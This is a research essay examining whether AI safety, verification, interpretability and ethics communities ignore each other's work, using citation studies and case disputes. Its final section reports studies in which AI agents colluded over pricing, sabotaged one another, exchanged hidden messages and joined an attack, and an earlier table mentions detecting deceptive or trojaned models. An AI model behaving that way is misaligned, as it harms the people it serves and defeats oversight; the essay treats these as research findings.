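Fallenstein and Kumar's paper addresses a problem that matters to both communities. Suppose an AI system takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Before replacing itself with an improved version that follows the same rule, it would try to prove in T that whatever T proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out in general. It states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. Fallenstein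 and Kumar got round this by adding a strong assumption from set theory, which let them build a model of the proof system inside itself and show that what it proves is true there.

In agent foundations, this is a question about agents that reason about themselves, and it is close to verification researchers' question of how far a proof checker can verify its own correctness. Each community could therefore use the other's work on at least one problem, which is a necessary condition for fragmentation. One joint paper can't show how often researchers miss such opportunities.

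It is also possible to trace a chain of co-authors from verification to agent foundations through machine learning safety.

| Joint work | Year | Co-authors who form the link |
|---|---|---|
| *Reluplex* | 2017 | Guy Katz and Clark Barrett |
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | 2024 | Clark Barrett and Joar Skalse |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 2019 | Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2019 | Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski |

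Katz and Demski are therefore at most four steps apart. This is only an illustration, because a path that somebody went looking for doesn't show how far apart typical members are. The path also depends on one paper with 17 authors.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is still the clearest attempt to join verification to AI safety. It proposes that a safe system should have a mathematical model of how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Verification researchers have long experience with such proofs. The world model raises the problem described in *Embedded Agency*, that a system inside the world can't hold a complete model of it. Papers that develop this proposal would ideally cite work from verification, AI safety and agent foundations.

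### Verification in recent safety work

Interest in combining the fields has grown since then. The 2026 SIGPLAN call for papers on AI agents and Max Tegmark's 2025 talk on "vericoding" are signs of this, but they are poor evidence about whether researchers in these fields read each other's work.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, whereas most AI researchers only have to show that a capability is present. Navaie looks to aviation and nuclear power for suitable standards, and recommends adversarial testing, scenario analysis and formal verification of particular ways a system could fail. The sentence recommending these methods cites five works, one from formal verification, by Katz and colleagues, and four from machine learning and AI safety. That mix is reasonable for a sentence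 about three methods, and the Katz citation is evidence that at least one safety author knows some verification work.

In the same paper, Navaie plans to survey at least 30 alignment papers from four areas: training from human feedback, adversarial testing, interpretability and robustness. The plan leaves out both formal verification and agent foundations. In a pilot of ten papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Including verification papers would probably raise the share with worst-case results, since a proof about every permitted input is a worst-case result by definition. The share citing an independent check might also rise if the coding rules counted proofs that anyone can recheck with a computer.

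Navaie uses "independent verification" to mean replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to make a system fail, none of which involves formal proof. A keyword search for "verification" would therefore group a paper calling for more audits with one about theorem provers. Such mistakes would make the two communities look closer in subject than they are, whether or not they cite each other.

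Such divisions can disappear quite fast. Leech and colleagues describe machine learning in 2012 as a set of separate communities, such as vision, language and speech, each with its own methods and conferences. Much of that separation faded once the same type of neural network worked well in all of them. AI systems that write proofs could similarly reduce the separation between verification and safety research, because safety researchers would use verification tools without first becoming specialists. Testing this would require citation counts from before and after such systems come into use.

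### A study that would fill the gap

The corpus would have to start from each community's own outlets. For verification, these are the proceedings of Computer Aided Verification and a few similar conferences, plus machine learning conference papers on proving properties of neural networks. For agent foundations, they are posts under LessWrong's Agent Foundations tag, MIRI's technical reports, and preprints by the people who wrote either. Safety and ethics papers could come from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's public dataset, once the verification and agent foundations papers are moved out of its safety set. People from each community should check the labels, and work that two communities claim should have a separate class. A forum series and its preprint should count as one work, because otherwise every link between them will be counted as a citation.

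The network links should be direct citations, extracted from the reference lists in PDFs and the hyperlinks in posts. The count should exclude links in comments, links to glossary pages and links to the next part of a series. Four communities can cite one another in twelve directions, and the study should report all twelve. It should also report posts and papers separately, because a short post with three links is not comparable to a paper with 60 references.

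The study could calculate Gomm and colleagues' ratio of citation rates for each boundary and, as a baseline, for the boundary between two branches of verification, such as automatic checking of hardware designs and computer-assisted proof in mathematics. If those branches cite each other as rarely as verification and agent foundations do, the gap is not unusual.

The most informative part would be a small set of closely matched pairs of papers, chosen by people who know both literatures without looking at the references. Papers on systems that replace themselves are an obvious place to start. Suppose authors cite closely related earlier work 10 per cent of the time when it comes from their own community. If they treated outside work the same way, ten pairs across the boundary would still produce no citations 35 per cent of the time, because 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35. It takes 29 pairs to bring that below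 5 per cent, and more if several pairs share an author. Agent foundations is so small that 29 good pairs may not exist. If people who know both fields searched hard and found only a handful, ordinary specialisation would be the better explanation for most of the missing citations.

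## Does isolation predict duplicated work?

When two communities study the same problem without reading each other's work, one may spend months producing something the other already has. This is probably the most common reason for worrying about isolation, but nobody seems to have counted duplicated work between any alignment communities. The best available evidence is a citation study of research on data tables and a dispute about interpretability, and both support the worry less than they first appear to.

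### What counts as duplicated work

Researchers duplicate work when they repeat an existing result or method without knowing of it. In a famous case from medicine, Mary Tai published a method in *Diabetes Care* in 1994 for finding the area under a patient's glucose curve by dividing it into strips and adding up their areas. Readers told the journal that this was the trapezoidal rule, which mathematicians had used for centuries.

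Several other things resemble duplication, including replication, which repeats earlier work on purpose. For example, Gomm and colleagues used language models to classify the questions in 18 benchmarks. To check whether the results were reliable, they repeated an earlier study that compared such classifications with a human expert's, and found similar agreement.

Independent discovery happens when two teams reach the same result at about the same time, so that neither could have read the other's work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research, credits two teams with first applying activation patching to neural networks, both in 2020. This technique copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see which parts affect the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't say what the teams knew of each other, but the dates make independent discovery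 likely.

Renaming gives an already named concept a new name, such as "adjusted homophily" for the assortativity coefficient. It doesn't necessarily waste research, but people who search for one name will miss papers that use the other.

A useful reframing describes a known thing in new terms that let people do something new. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that word2vec, a popular neural method for turning words into lists of numbers, was implicitly factorising a matrix of word statistics, much as older methods did explicitly. Researchers could then apply what they knew about matrices to word2vec.

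Citation data can't reliably distinguish these cases. Replicators cite the original work, but duplicators and independent discoverers don't, and people who rename or reframe it may or may not.

### What the argument needs

The claim that isolation wastes effort depends on four premises:

1. The two groups face the same problem.
2. Neither group knows of the other's work. (If the earlier group knew what the later one was doing, it could say something.)
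3. Knowing would have changed what they did.
4. The repetition brought no gain that made up for its cost.

Citation counts are relevant mainly to the second premise, and they are weak evidence even for that. The third is hard to establish because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. A team may know that a method exists and still build its own because the existing code doesn't suit its models. The fourth can be false even when the first three are true. Medical researchers have cited Tai's paper hundreds of times, so it may have introduced the trapezoidal rule to people who would never have looked for it in a mathematics textbook.

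The first two premises are also in tension. Isolation makes people more likely to miss each other's work, but communities are often isolated because they have few problems in common. Suppose two communities share 100 problems, and a team that takes up one of them misses the other community's work 10 per cent of the time. That produces about 10 duplicates. Two more isolated communities might share only 5 problems and miss each other's work 90 per cent of the time, which produces 4 or 5. More isolation therefore doesn't necessarily mean more duplication, even if every missed paper leads to a duplicate.

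### The closest quantitative test

Gomm and colleagues come closest to testing the claim with numbers. Most of the 181 papers on data tables they studied belong to one of three tasks: answering questions about a table, translating questions into database queries (text-to-SQL), and building agents that analyse data. Among the 18,243 pairs in which one paper could have cited the other, it did so in 10.6 per cent of pairs with the same task label and 1.8 per cent of pairs with different labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random 10,000 times, a gap this large almost never appeared.

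Their most relevant result concerns citation between systems with similar designs. They recorded which of five capabilities each system had, such as retrieving the right tables or presenting the output, and counted how many each pair shared. Among systems for the same task, the citation rate rose from 5.6 per cent for the least similar pairs to 18.5 per cent for the most similar. Between systems for different tasks, it never exceeded 3.0 per cent, however similar the pair.

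Ordinary specialisation can't easily explain such a gap between equally similar systems, so the gap looks like fragmentation. This evidence is better than anything published so far about AI safety and AI ethics, because it combines citations with a measure of what the papers have in common.

The result shows that similar systems go uncited, but it doesn't show that the researchers who built them were unaware of each other. With 100 feasible papers under each label, an average author would cite about 11 from their own task and 2 from another, so many of these authors evidently knew that the other literature existed. Gomm and colleagues introduce the analysis to support the claim that researchers who build similar systems are often unaware of each other. After presenting the results, they more carefully call a missing citation evidence of "non-engagement" rather than proof of unawareness.

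The result also does not show that effort was wasted. Two systems that both retrieve tables and write summaries can use quite different methods, and the work on one need not repeat any findings from the other. The labels also partly reflect practical differences, such as the assumed input format. Authors usually have to compare their system with earlier ones on the same benchmark, so they cite work on their own task even if they have read widely outside it.

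Someone could check for duplication directly by reading the most similar pairs of papers with no citation between them. This would be feasible because the review's 58 systems make only 1,653 pairs. But the result would apply only to research on tables, and it wouldn't show whether alignment communities overlap as much as these three tasks do.

### The charge against interpretability researchers in AI safety

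The best-known accusation of duplication in alignment research concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. In 2023 the safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety had reinvented, reframed or renamed several lines of existing work. He had recently helped write a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks, and only 4 of its 21 subsections on methods consisted largely of work from the safety community. He also said he had often heard people in that community advise junior researchers to start projects rather than focus on reading the literature.

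| Work in AI safety | Earlier or parallel work | Casper's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity and superposition | Entanglement and disentanglement | Two groups study one problem under different names |
| Explaining a network as a set of "circuits" | Program synthesis and program translation | The work depends on a problem that other fields already know to be very hard |
| Contrast-consistent search, a way to detect false statements | Contrastive probing | A new name, and no discussion of the literature on probes |
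| Detecting deceptive models | Detecting trojans, behaviours that an attacker hides in a model | Almost the same technical problem |

Only some of these are accusations of duplication. Casper acknowledged that many safety researchers already understood the connection with trojans and were doing good work on it. The complaint about program synthesis is that researchers overlooked a useful neighbouring field, and one reader objected that "reinventing" was much too strong a word.

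Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how such a gap could have opened. Language-processing researchers were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, and had a popular workshop on the subject from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, which did depart from the usual methods in that field. When Olah's colleagues and others turned to language models in 2021, they entered an area where a research community already had similar aims.

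The newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023. Some of them argued against publishing because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many language-processing researchers did not know the other community existed. Once the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences, members of the older community complained on social media that the newcomers were rediscovering known results. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

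Probing is a good test of the third premise, that knowing about earlier work would have changed what researchers did. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal values. Language-processing researchers found that, without careful experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so they developed better baselines and simpler probes. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the old criticisms also apply to recent probing work in mechanistic interpretability, including the lack of evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds. A team that knew this history would have had good reason to add controls, so isolation here may lead to repeated mistakes more than repeated discoveries.

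Saphra and Wiegreffe's history doesn't show how common this was. Much of its evidence for the clash comes from social media posts, and both of them had published in the older community. They do credit the newer one with an advance. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, and the mechanistic work on "induction heads" explained how pairs of them work together to continue a repeated pattern.

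### Superposition and disentanglement

Individual neurons in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Mechanistic interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They often explain them by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Work on disentanglement, which goes back to at least 2012, aims for networks in which each part represents one factor, such as an object's colour or position.

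A small example shows how superposition works. Suppose a network has two neurons and must store three features, and gives each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the sum of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored values by that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces any negative result with 0.

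| Active features | Stored values | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, recovers two at half strength, and loses all three when they occur together. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

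Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. If two neurons store only two features, along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that for three features in two dimensions. Superposition and entanglement are therefore closely related but distinct, and a method that undoes one may fail on the other.

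The second premise also looks weak here. Casper thought the researchers who wrote the main papers of 2017 and 2020 knew the literature on entanglement but didn't engage with it thoroughly. He found the discussion of related work much better by 2022. By his account, then, the researchers renamed a known topic and cited earlier work thinly, rather than repeating it unknowingly.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also shows how researchers can benefit from older work. It compares superposition with compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. The paper's toy networks solve a similar problem with weaker tools, so they need at least as many dimensions as compressed sensing does. Known results from compressed sensing therefore limit how much superposition is possible. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic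 first released in 2024, credits several older ideas and traces the modern notion of superposition partly to a study of word embeddings by Arora and colleagues.

Casper's better example of possible duplication was the softmax linear unit, a component that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022. It makes neurons in the same layer compete so that each will represent fewer things. Other researchers had already used this kind of competition for the same purpose, and the 2012 image classifier AlexNet contained a version of it. Casper thought the Anthropic paper made its technique seem newer than it was. But he showed only that the idea was old, not that anyone had built the same component before or that the Anthropic researchers would have done something else if they had known about the earlier work.

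### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A reader of Casper's post suggested another possible duplicate, but admitted to not having looked closely. Causal scrubbing, a method that the safety organisation Redwood Research released in 2022, was similar to work that Atticus Geiger and others at Stanford University had been publishing. The Stanford work was based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a complicated one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* dates an early version of this approach to 2020.

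Both methods test a claim about what happens inside a neural network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons stores a + b before later neurons add c.

To test this in the Stanford way, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), which should give 6, but replaces the values in those neurons with their values from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the explanation is right, the neurons now hold 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The explanation's "interchange intervention accuracy" is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

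In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is right. The replacement values could come from a run on (0, 3, 8), because 0 + 3 equals 1 + 2, and the output should still be 6. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* calls these swaps "behavior-preserving resampling ablations".

The swap is the same operation under two names, but the full methods differ. Causal scrubbing compares average outputs, so errors can cancel out. If two outputs should be 6 and 12 but come out as 12 and 6, the average is still 9, although both answers are wrong. Causal scrubbing also treats each route through the network separately, which lets it combine values from more inputs at once. As a result, each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. One alignment researcher at first called the differences implementation details but found more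 of them after comparing the methods closely, so suspected duplicates can look more alike before anyone examines them.

One of the developers of causal scrubbing replied that the team had known the Stanford work well, considered it importantly different, and forgotten to cite it in the forum post. This is a warning for citation studies, because a missing citation should be most informative when two pieces of work are this similar, yet the team apparently knew the earlier work. The developer's word is the only evidence for that, but it is easy to believe that they forgot a citation in a forum post.

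Researchers could still benefit from reading both literatures. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial examples with known correct explanations. The method identified those explanations accurately, but it also had limitations. In one example, part of a computation holds 1/x where the proposed explanation has x. For positive numbers, each value determines the other, so no permitted swap changes the output, and the wrong explanation passes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) notes that interchange intervention accuracy has the same limitation. A researcher who followed only the Stanford papers could have missed a warning that applied to their own method.

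### The defence of reframing

Some readers rejected Casper's assumption that repetition is bad. One argued that reinventing, renaming and even starting from scratch can all help a field progress. The reader considered it normal for several groups to study one topic in different terms, and said critics should have to show that a particular group claimed as new something already in a particular earlier paper. The reader also thought that people often work on the same idea but rarely do exactly the same technical work.

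Casper replied that the different vocabularies had confused and limited him. He also thought the disentanglement literature had produced valuable ways to build more interpretable networks, while the safety community had not.

The defence is convincing when a new description leads to new work. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, research on superposition prompted efforts to separate the overlapping features using dictionary learning. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal values as a longer list with few active entries. It is still uncertain how much this has achieved. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that language-processing researchers had long been interested in sparse encodings too. In one set of benchmark tests, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the network's ordinary dimensions for locating particular concepts.

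Causal abstraction is a clearer example. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes causal scrubbing, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in one mathematical language. This required extending the theory, because existing versions matched each high-level variable to its own separate set of low-level parts. They couldn't handle features spread over overlapping sets of neurons, as in the example with three features and two neurons. Mechanistic interpretability researchers routinely study such features, so their separate work gave the theorists a problem worth solving. The fourth premise rules out this kind of gain.

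### How far the communities have come together

The dispute is now more than three years old, and the literatures seem to have moved closer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) discusses causal abstraction, activation patching and causal scrubbing together as related work. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses both disputed terms in its title. It uses sparse autoencoders to recover features from small networks that store them in different arrangements, and calls this disentanglement.

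*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has Casper and Geiger among its co-authors, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. This is good evidence that people on different sides of the dispute can agree on a list of problems. With at least 25 authors, the paper would also add 300 or more links to a co-authorship network.

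Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, conclude that the clash led to a productive dialogue in which both communities began to integrate their methods, but they don't measure this. A year earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported more cautiously that mechanistic researchers had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but still mostly avoided specialised language-processing venues. When Transformer published its article on insularity in AI safety, one reader replied that most of the criticism was a few years out of date, and another that most scholars in the MATS fellowship publish at a major conference. These are also impressions, although the MATS claim would be easy to check.

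### Crowding on popular topics

Researchers can also duplicate each other's work without any boundary between communities, because many of them choose the same topic at once. Suppose 50 teams each pick one of 100 equally attractive problems without consulting each other. There are 1,225 pairs of teams, and each pair has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the same problem, so on average about 12 pairs will. If an exciting result draws all 50 teams to 20 problems, the expected number rises to about 61. This can happen even if the teams read the same papers and attend the same conferences, because they may not know about each other's unfinished work.

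Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found signs of crowding in the natural sciences. They searched 41.3 million papers in six disciplines and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Later papers that cited the same original cited each other 22 per cent less often when that original used AI. The researchers call these groups of later papers "lonely crowds", and suggest that AI draws scientists towards established topics with plenty of data.

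Hao and colleagues also compared about 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. In about 52 million of these pairs, the papers also cite each other. Pairs that didn't cite each other were usually further apart in subject. But the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 76.5 per cent closer in subject than the closest pairs that did, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign of overlapping research.

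That last figure may partly reflect sample size. The sample had about ten times as many non-citing pairs as citing ones, and the smallest value in a larger sample tends to be smaller. For example, the lowest of 10 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages about 0.09, and the lowest of 100 averages about 0.01. The effect on distances between papers may be much weaker, but it works in the same direction. Some of the closest pairs might also be two versions of one paper. Checking a few hundred of them by hand would show how many are separate papers that duplicate work.

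The study deliberately excludes computer science, so it provides no direct evidence about alignment research. Crowding is plausible there, however. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 works that followed Anthropic's promising 2023 results with sparse autoencoders, all within about a year. These works probably overlapped somewhat, even though they all followed the same source. Hao and colleagues accept that such overlap may also help scientists replicate and extend results.

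Timing can help distinguish crowding from isolation. Crowding should produce repeats within months of each other, about as often within a community as between communities, while isolation should produce repeats years after the original, mostly between communities. The interpretability cases don't fit either explanation well. Their timing looks more like isolation, since causal scrubbing came two years after the first Stanford work and the 2020 work on superposition came eight years after the early work on entanglement. But in both cases the later researchers seem to have known of the earlier work, and they had their own reasons for taking a different approach.

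A study could answer this question by collecting pairs of papers matched for how similar their methods are, some from within one community and some from across a boundary. Specialists would judge whether the later paper in each pair repeats the earlier one, and the later paper's authors would say what they had read when they started. If researchers unknowingly repeated work just as often within communities as across the boundary, persuading them to read across it would do little to reduce such repetition. Announcing work in progress earlier would probably help more.

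## Does isolation predict neglected questions?

Readers can identify duplicated work by comparing the two papers, but a neglected question may have no papers at all. Nobody can tell from a citation map whether a blank area represents an important question or nothing.

### Why neglect needs an outside standard

A neglected question gets less work than its importance and tractability warrant, by some stated standard. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's topic labels include the mining and electronic waste behind AI hardware (used twice) and mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model with goals of its own (used 14 times). Presumably no paper connects these topics, and probably none should. A map might show the same gap between work on blocking jailbreaks and work on how people can appeal against automated decisions, but there researchers could usefully study how often safeguards block innocent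 users and what those users can do about it.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, provide one possible standard. They had 53 experts rate research areas from a list of 105 on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25. Research on interactions between several AI systems did well:

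| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 | 8 |
| Safety of interacting agents and the new abilities they show together | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 | 11 |

These scores come from very few raters. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent metrics had given it a 2 for importance instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 16.57, below the area ranked 15th. Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30 of 76, not of 105 as O'Brien and colleagues say, because they had dropped 29 areas with too few ratings. They also recruited raters mainly by inviting people who had written the papers cited as examples of each area, and who have reason to think their own area matters.

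The score leaves out how much work already exists. Evaluations of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons came second, although AI companies and government institutes already do them. O'Brien and colleagues think these evaluations are still underfunded. They may be right, but showing it requires a count of the existing work as well as a rating.

Researchers in different communities may also disagree on the standard. A threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion suits someone worried about catastrophes better than someone who studies wrongful arrests. The survey deliberately left out governance and social research, and none of its five privacy areas got enough ratings to be ranked.

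Different questions look neglected under another standard. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 per cent for several risks, including environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment", even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used their four labels for AI's environmental effects only 35 times and their label for job losses and wage polarisation 15 times, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. By MIT's standard, the ethics conferences may be neglecting two of their own subjects, which a gap between safety and ethics would not explain. Economists also study job losses in journals outside the corpus, so a question that looks neglected in these papers may get plenty of work elsewhere.

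### Why a gap might hide something useful

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. He got the idea by connecting two sets of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's often have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with the primary form of the condition, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

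Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for cases where one literature shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and nobody has asked whether A affects C. Such cases are probably the best argument that isolation causes neglect, because the lack of contact between the two literatures directly explains why nobody asked the question.

Estimating how often this happens is much harder. If one literature connects A with 20 intermediate effects, and each of those appears in 50 other literatures, there are 1,000 possible chains. Most will be false, trivial or already known. People remember the fish oil example because it worked, and nobody keeps a list of the isolated literatures that turned out to have no useful connection. Swanson's task was also easier because "blood viscosity" means the same thing in both sets of papers, whereas "robustness" and "alignment" often change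 meaning between AI communities.

The sociologist Ronald Burt makes a similar argument about people. Burt calls a gap between two groups with few contacts a structural hole. Someone with contacts on both sides hears ideas that are ordinary in one group and new in the other. Burt's measure of how much a person's contacts overlap is called constraint:

constraint of i = the sum over i's contacts j of [p(i, j) + the sum over other contacts q of p(i, q) × p(q, j)]²

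Here p(i, j) is the share of i's links that go to j. In the first invented network, Chen's only co-authors are Ben and Dara, who have never written a paper together, so Chen's constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If Ben and Dara write one together, each has three co-authors, and Chen's constraint rises to 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3)², or about 0.89. Chen then loses most of the advantage, because Ben and Dara can hear about each other's work directly.

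For *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), Burt collected ideas for improving the business from several hundred managers at an electronics company, and two senior managers rated them. Managers with lower constraint tended to have better-rated ideas. Their contacts may have helped, or capable people may both attract more varied contacts and have better ideas.

Even if Burt is right, long-lasting gaps between groups may not contain many good questions. If connecting two groups is rewarding, people have a reason to do it, so the gaps that last for years may be those where several people have already looked and found nothing worth studying. This objection is weaker where researchers are rewarded for staying in one field, as they may be in safety and ethics.

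### Why less contact might keep more ideas alive

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that scientists can communicate too much. In a model Zollman published in 2007, scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new method that is slightly better, though they don't know that. In each round, every scientist uses whichever method seems better, sees the results of the colleagues they are linked to, and updates their beliefs. Only people who use the new method produce evidence about it, so if a run of bad luck persuades everyone to drop it, they never discover their mistake. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups took longer to agree than densely connected ones but settled on the better method more often.

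Suppose, for example, that the old method works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 60 per cent. Three teams each try the new method on five cases and keep it if it works in at least three.

| | Each team keeps the new method | All three teams drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams share no results | 68% | 3% |
| Teams pool all 15 results | 79% | 21% |

Sharing results makes each team more likely to choose correctly, but it also makes the field more likely to abandon the better method. In the sparse network, a team that has lucky early results with the better method can keep using it until its evidence convinces the others. The other teams must eventually hear about that evidence, so the model supports slow communication rather than none.

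Later work gives reasons to doubt how widely this applies. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the model's settings and found that sparse networks helped mainly when learning was hard, with few scientists, small samples and little difference between the methods. Likewise, in the example, if each team tries 100 cases instead of five, the chance that all three drop the better method is below 1 in 1,000 whether or not they share results. Frey and Šešelja changed several of the model's simplifying assumptions and found that the results varied greatly with the conditions. Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for good solutions to a problem, and the better-connected groups did better.

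Zollman's argument also concerns a different kind of loss from Swanson's. The scientists in his model all work on one question, and separation protects methods that some of them already use. Isolation could therefore preserve approaches within each community, but it cannot lead either community to questions between them that neither has asked. For example, the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study rated practical evaluation well above the theory of machine learning. If every researcher and funder followed that ranking, a line of theory that would have proved useful might disappear, and a community that ignored the ranking could keep it going.

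### What the bridging papers leave out

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have the most direct evidence on which questions are neglected between safety and ethics. They classed 59 papers as bridging, meaning that the papers discuss the other field's positions and combine both fields' concerns. None of the 59 addresses "robustness and adversarial resilience", compared with 20.19 per cent of the disengaged papers. If bridging papers addressed it at the same rate, we would expect about 12 to do so, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 600,000.

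So luck doesn't explain this, but robustness isn't a neglected topic either. The 20.19 per cent amounts to about 685 papers, making it one of the busiest subjects in the collection. At most, researchers are neglecting the robustness questions that concern both fields, such as whether a defence against attacks works less well for some groups of users.

The category is also much broader than its name suggests. Its 14 labels appear 944 times, and fewer than a quarter of those uses concern deliberate attacks or hidden backdoors. The most common label, used 217 times, is for making systems work on unfamiliar data. Another, used 124 times, is for learning efficiently from limited experience, and few people would expect a paper on that topic to discuss the disagreements between safety and ethics.

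The scoring rules make a zero even more likely, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give little credit for mixing topics from both fields. Papers that combine fairness and robustness do exist, despite the figure of zero out of 59. The label for fairness under changing data appears 78 times, and one for robustness methods that serve fairness appears 10 times. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mention a paper that combines robustness, fairness and causality in a single measure, but they class it as coexistence because it raises ethics concerns only in its motivation.

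The bridging papers lack technical work on robustness that also discusses how the two fields disagree. It isn't obvious that anyone needs more of that work, since an engineer can fix a filter that wrongly blocks one dialect without taking a position on the dispute between safety and ethics.

### When many AI systems interact

Collective safety is a better candidate for a neglected question. It concerns what can go wrong among many AI systems even if each is safe by itself, including collusion, failures to coordinate, and failures that affect many systems at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it important but underexplored. Only six of the 163 papers they placed outside the disengaged class deal with it, and the ratings in O'Brien and colleagues' survey support their view that it is important.

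Of the 163 papers that engage with the other field, six (3.7 per cent) take up the subject. Across the whole collection, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used their labels for conflicting goals, miscoordination, social dilemmas and collusion among AI systems 180 times, including only six for collusion. Since one paper can carry several labels, between 66 and 180 papers received them, or about 2 to 5 per cent of all 3,555. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different methods, but papers that engage with the other field seem about as likely as the others to take up the subject. If it was neglected in mid-2025, it was neglected generally, and the divide between safety and ethics is a poor explanation.

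Interest has grown since then. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) says that safety research focused mostly on single agents until recently, and that work on multi-agent systems has grown dramatically because of large language models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats multi-agent risks as a separate category. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reviews experiments on hidden messages between agents, manipulated debates, and harmful behaviour that spreads from one compromised agent to others.

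All four cite a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues at the Cooperative AI Foundation and elsewhere. The report distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people don't want. Shared terms like these make it easier for newcomers to find each other's work.

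Real incidents have probably done at least as much to attract researchers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which Anthropic's pricing agents colluded and agents with incompatible goals went as far as sabotage. It also describes a cybersecurity incident in which OpenAI agents made contact through a shared store of software packages, and most of the agents active there joined the attack. Safety researchers could see that such events matter without closer ties to ethics.

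These papers make it hard to call collective safety abandoned, so the six bridging papers are mostly evidence that safety and ethics don't share the question. None of this shows that collective safety now gets as much work as it deserves.

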